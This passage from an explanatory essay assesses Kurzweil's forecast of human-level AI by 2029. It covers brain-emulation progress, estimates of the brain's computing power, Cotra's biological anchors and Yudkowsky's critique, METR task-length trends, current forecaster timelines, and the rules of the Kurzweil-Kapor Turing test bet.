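Nobody has yet turned the map into a simulation that sees as a mouse does. Most connections in detailed models of mouse cortex are still inferred, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The researchers also recorded the neurons of living mice watching videos and trained an artificial neural network on the recordings. The network predicted the neurons' responses to new videos well without using the wiring.

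Mapping a whole human brain is a long way off. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years since 1986, and at that rate the total would take about 70 years to fall to $1 billion. AI has recently made the slow work of checking for errors much cheaper, which could shorten that time considerably, but human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish.

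Researchers would still need recordings of brain activity as well as the wiring. Because these recordings are hard to get in mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying the results to larger ones. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Computing power is a less serious obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, the same as Kurzweil's figure for copying a particular person. To test feasibility, researchers have already used large GPU clusters to simulate networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. These simulations do not behave like people, because nobody has the data to set their connections correctly. The hardware Kurzweil predicted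 is arriving without the brain-derived software he expected to run on it, and a full reverse-engineering of the brain is very unlikely to be ready by 2029.

### Getting the software by training

AI developers have made rapid progress without copying the brain. To make a language model, they train an artificial neural network to predict the next word in passages of text. A method called backpropagation calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to an error, and the training program adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the model predicts text very well. Developers then train it further on tasks such as answering questions or writing programs, and reinforce answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic tests.

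Developers don't have to program the rules of grammar or the facts of geography into a language model. A model will better predict the word after "The capital of Peru is" if it stores the answer, and will better complete a worked sum if it can do arithmetic. Current models can write software and answer difficult questions in most academic subjects, yet their developers cannot explain what most of the individual parameters do.

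In language models, a compact design produces a far larger result, much as Kurzweil described in his genome argument. A program that trains a small language model can be about a thousand lines long, or 25,000 bytes at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, while a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters is four million times larger. Companies use much longer programs, mostly to coordinate thousands of chips, but the learning method is still compact. The rest of the information in the model comes from the training data.

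Brain research inspired artificial neurons, and the designers of convolutional networks took ideas from the visual cortex. But the transformer, the design behind most language models, does not copy any known brain region. Backpropagation is also unlikely to have come from reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that brains do not appear to have the backward connections it would need, though he noted that it worked well in computers.

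Kurzweil can also say that he never expected people to write an intelligent program line by line. His companies had trained speech-recognition software on thousands of hours of recordings, and he predicted that future AI would learn from data too. He was mainly wrong about where the learning methods would come from. He called the brain the best available source, but engineers got a long way by trying out designs and keeping the ones that worked.

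### Whether a learner is easier to build than a brain is to understand

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, argued in 2020 that building AI inspired by the brain is much easier than understanding the brain. Part of the brain's complexity comes from being made of cells, and a programmer doesn't have to copy that part. Much of the rest is what the brain has learned, such as a language or the faces of friends. An engineer needs the learning method, and the machine can then learn the contents itself, just as developers train language models that they cannot fully explain.

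On this view, the complexity brake slows neuroscientists much more than engineers, because neuroscientists must explain every new type of neuron, while engineers need one only if it does something useful that a simpler program cannot. Byrnes's argument does not establish that the brain's learning method is simple, and the method may depend on many inborn circuits that direct a baby's attention and shape what it wants. But language models have made a simple method considerably more plausible, because they show that a short learning program can produce a wide range of abilities.

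Allen and Greaves were right to doubt that neuroscience would speed up enough to supply the software for human-level AI, but efforts to create that software from scratch have advanced much faster than they expected. This makes it hard to argue that people must understand the brain in detail before machines can match it at difficult mental work.

Engineers may still have to understand the brain before they can reproduce some of its abilities. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 12, whereas developers train large language models on more than 100,000 times as many. Children also keep learning from each day's experience, while most models' connection strengths are fixed once training ends. If engineers cannot close these gaps by trial and error, they may need to find out how the brain learns, and progress would again depend on neuroscience.

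Training is a less complete substitute when the goal is the merger. It can help interpret a person's brain signals, as it already does for people with implants, but it needs recordings from that person's brain. Copying someone into a machine would require even more. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary did not mention, it would probably invent one. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

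## From brain comparisons to timelines for human-level AI

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. He expected human-level machines at about the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, earlier than he predicted, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 also starts from hardware parity and adds a decade for the software. But the date of parity depends on which computer one counts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. A supercomputer first reached that speed in 2008. By 2020, on Carlsmith's figures, ten of Nvidia's V100 chips could reach it for about $100,000. A $999 graphics card came close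 in 2025, if 4-bit operations count, so the dates for this single brain estimate span 17 years. Kurzweil's threshold of $1,000 is better suited to predicting when human-level machines will be common than when somebody will first build one, because a company would pay far more than $1,000 for the first.

Parity also leaves out the computation needed for training. A computer fast enough to play the board game Go well might be far too slow to learn how. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing about 5 million games. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need 570 years to play that many.

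### The computing in one childhood

A simple way to bring in training is to ask how much computing a brain does while it grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the answer is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

AI developers passed this total some time ago. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, according to outside estimates. The table repeats the comparison for Kurzweil's and Dettmers's estimates of the brain's computing speed. The last column shows how long the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra would take to do the same amount of computing, at roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

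| Brain, FLOP/s | Total by age 32, FLOP | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes | Time on Astra's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 | 6 hours |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 10^25 | 2 | 50 | 2 days |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 630 years |

No known model has been trained with 10^30 FLOP. But GPT-4 was trained with twenty times 10^24 FLOP and was not human-level, so 10^24 was not enough. The reason may be that the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. It is at least as likely that current training methods get less out of each operation than a brain does, since language models need far more words than a child hears. That comparison also makes the child look more efficient than it is, because evolution had already arranged much of its brain before birth, and the lifetime total doesn't include the computation that required.

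### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on such comparisons. She estimated when some project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone differs from human-level AI, although a machine that could do everything people do would probably reach it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she derived the training compute required from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

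Her lifetime anchor is the calculation above with a large upward adjustment. She settled on a median of 10^28 FLOP, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, used enough computing to produce an AI that could transform the world.

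Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural-network anchors. She imagined a model that does about as much computing in each "subjective second" as a brain does in one second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, about as many as a person reads in a second. She gave the model as many parameters as today's networks have for that amount of computing, and used measured trends to estimate how many training examples it would need.

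She then had to decide how long each example would last. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately. One that is learning to run a company might have to wait a year. Suppose that the model uses 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^13 examples:

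examples of one second: 10^15 × 10^13 × 1 = 10^28 FLOP
examples of about a day: 10^15 × 10^13 × 10^5 = 10^33 FLOP

Cotra didn't know which length was right, so she used a short range (up to about 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, or about 800 million. Each training example lasts years, because it takes much of a lifetime for natural selection to test a genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that, on average, each computed as much as a nematode worm. Neurons have existed for around 10^16 seconds, so her total of 10^41 FLOP implies about 10,000 FLOP/s per worm.

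| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

To turn the totals into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on a single model would rise to at most 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. She estimated a 10 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute that followed, reports that her estimate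 for 2100 was almost 80 percent.

An error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s matters more here than in Kurzweil's calculation. A higher estimate implies a larger model, which needs more training examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the model's size, raising the brain estimate a thousandfold raises the training compute a millionfold.

### Why her median moved

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at the forecast with six years of data. It relies on John Crox's analysis of what he calls effective compute, the computing used in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because each year computing grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. She was close on spending and prices but had expected algorithms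 to improve by only about 30 percent a year.

The difference compounds quickly. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, and the short-horizon anchor is a billion times higher:

at 3.6 times a year: 9 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 16 years, or 2036
at 10.7 times a year: 9 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 9 years, or 2029

Cotra expected growth to slow down eventually, so her own dates were later than this simple version gives.

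Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that in 2019 a network needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, which meant that the computing required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers had worked directly on that benchmark but could not do the same with a transformative model. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

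Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. The median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. This suggests that the model's structure was sound and its inputs were wrong, but it only weakly supports 2030 itself, because nobody can check that date yet and by 2025 everyone in the field knew which dates other forecasters had come to favour.

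In 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. Her main reason, more than faster algorithms, was that she had come to think a model could transform the world by automating most AI research, which would then speed up progress on everything else. That requires less than automating all of science. Short training examples also seemed more likely to be enough, because much of AI research consists of writing code that a computer can test immediately. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone than the one in her report.

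### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that all such forecasts fail because brains and computers use computation in completely different ways. He compared computation to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thinks the comparison of computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

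In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and he did not think an allowance for better algorithms solved this. If the computing required halves every two or three years, then researchers with the methods of 2006 and roughly fifty times the computing should have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021, which he found absurd.

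This criticism was very good, and the number it addressed turned out to be wrong. Growth of 30 percent a year for 15 years is a factor of about 50. At the threefold annual growth in Crox's analysis, the factor is about 14 million, which is much easier to believe. But effective compute has tracked progress since 2020, which counts against Yudkowsky's wider claim. He expected researchers to reach human-level AI by some route that the model did not describe, and he suspected that a GPT-style model enlarged to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the method has not changed in this way and that larger models have kept improving. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that Cotra's dates were too late, but mostly wrong about the reason.

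Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, responded to the energy comparison. He would take an energy forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about the energy an insect uses. He thought something like this was true of computation. He also considered Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive for its time, since most people gave no thought to human-level AI then. That judgment is generous, because the forecast missed its date, but Moravec was probably closer than anyone who expected human-level AI to take centuries.

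### The brain as proof that a budget is enough

Karnofsky's main reply to Yudkowsky was that nobody needed to claim the method could pinpoint when transformative AI would arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting a rough upper limit on the date. If a project could afford to train a transformative model by brute force in some year, somebody will probably have done so by then or found a cheaper way.

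Carlsmith uses the brain in a similar way, and compares it to a bridge. If an old brick bridge contains 100,000 bricks, a builder knows that 100,000 are enough for a similar bridge, but not what the minimum is or how to lay them. Likewise, if the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, then that much computing power is enough to match it, but we still don't know the minimum or how to write the software.

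Yudkowsky's own arguments support this use of the brain. He is confident that a machine could match a person with less computation than the brain uses, because neurons are so slow. A brain has to recognise a face in about a hundred sequential steps, while a chip can take billions of steps each second. A fast machine can always imitate many slow ones by simulating each in turn, but the reverse is not always possible.

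The proof is good for running a mind but much weaker for training one. A childhood's 10^24 FLOP was enough for brains that evolution had already designed, which does not prove that engineers starting from random connection strengths could manage with the same amount. Evolution did start from nothing, and it took 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. That total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be more than their nervous systems would require.

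### What the abilities of current models show

Difficult mental work probably doesn't always require a machine with 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^30 FLOP of training. Grok 4 was trained with about one two-thousandth of that 10^30 FLOP, and a large model can write computer programs while running at about 10^13 FLOP/s. If Dettmers's figure were a minimum for such work, today's models should be far worse at it than they are.

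AI models are a limited guide to what goes on in the brain, since a machine can often match a person's result with far less computing. A person writing a program is also seeing, breathing, sitting upright and forming memories. The models still lack some human abilities, such as learning continually from a small amount of experience, and those abilities might account for much of the brain's computation.

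They do not confirm 10^15 either. A model might fall short of people after 500 lifetimes of training because the brain computes more than Carlsmith thinks, because the training method is wasteful, or because the developers chose the wrong data. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP came to match people at everything, it would show that 10^30 was unnecessary, but not how much computing a brain does. The lower figures now look like the better guide for forecasting AI, but hardware passed them years ago, so the brain estimate is of little help in predicting the years ahead.

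### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasters have therefore stopped asking how far computers are from the brain and now ask how quickly AI is getting better at useful work. The most popular measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to find the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two and a half years later. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

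Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses such a trend to estimate when a model will complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, the point at which its author thinks AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. Assuming that task length doubles every 170 days, the post puts this four years away, around 2029. Four years contain 8.6 doublings, so the 4.2-month doubling time since estimated by the UK's AI Security Institute would bring the date forward to about August 2028. The author had little confidence in extending the trend to 2029, since growth in computing might slow towards the end of the period and growth in task length might speed up.

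This method avoids most of the weak steps in the biological ones. It needs no estimate of what a synapse computes or how wasteful training is, and researchers can check the trend against new models every few months, whereas nobody can test the evolution anchor. But forecasters still have to guess how long a task a model must handle to count as human-level, much as Cotra guessed the horizon length. Software tasks are unusually easy to practise and mark, so progress may be slower in jobs where success takes months to judge. METR is also running out of long tasks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

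### Where 2029 stands among current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, uses METR's trend in task length to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" will need. Its model still depends on computing, but not on a comparison with the brain. A company has an automated coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in its mid-2026 update. Because the milestone covers only coding, human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense could come some time later even if the group is right.

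Metaculus, the forecasting site that Kurzweil cites in his 2024 book, has several questions that differ mainly in how much the AI must be able to do. Its "weakly general" AI has to pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Its stricter "general" AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The last task requires robotics, which Kurzweil's Turing test does not.

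*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a still more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
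|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | an AI passes a valid Turing test | by 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "general" AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | better than top professionals at all non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050 |

The last two dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its experts substantially underestimate progress.

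Kurzweil's date is therefore typical for a machine that can converse as well as a person, and early for one that can do every desk job better than nearly everyone. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions, but some of it must be real disagreement, because an AI that could pass a long hostile interview and write professional software would already meet much of the institute's definition.

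### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor is the only version of the 2029 forecast with written rules. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives Kapor's prediction as "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." A computer has until the end of 2029 to pass. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

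*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message: one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The candidates may invent life stories. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks all four from least human (1) to most human (4).

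The computer has to succeed on both counts. At least two judges must take it for a person, and its median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Here is a result that would pass:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking requirement is harsh because even a perfect imitation could fail it by bad luck. The judges could only rank the candidates at random, so the computer would sometimes finish behind two of the people. Kurzweil would have more than one chance, because each session includes at least three trials and he can call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the funding. The rules do not set how many of the three trials the computer must win. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member,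 will settle the details.

The definition of a human is strange given Kurzweil's other forecasts. Judges and human candidates may not enhance their intelligence with machines, whether neural implants or external computers. Kurzweil calls smartphones "brain extenders", so by his account hardly anyone using one today would qualify.

Weaker tests have already produced claims of success. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He did not claim to have won the bet, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

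Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants chose it 73 percent of the time, compared with only 36 percent without those instructions. Participants would choose a perfect imitation 50 percent of the time, so at 73 percent they were relying on signs of humanity that the machine displayed better than people did.

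That experiment meets Turing's original description but falls far short of what the bet requires. In the bet's two hours, a judge has time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or notice that it never gets bored. The committee can also choose judges who know the usual signs of a language model. Even so, Metaculus forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. In October 2025, they gave an 85 percent chance of a yes to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020).

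AI companies have little reason to build a model that could win the bet. They train their models to say that they are AI and to answer as quickly and knowledgeably as they can, and either behavior would lose the bet within minutes. To win, somebody would have to train a model to make typing errors, forget things and claim ignorance of most subjects. Kurzweil could lose because nobody had trained such a model, even in a year when AI did most people's jobs. He could also win with a model that was charming in conversation but unable to carry out a month of research. That wouldn't fulfill the broader forecast he gives in interviews, that AI will be as good as the most skilled people in most fields.
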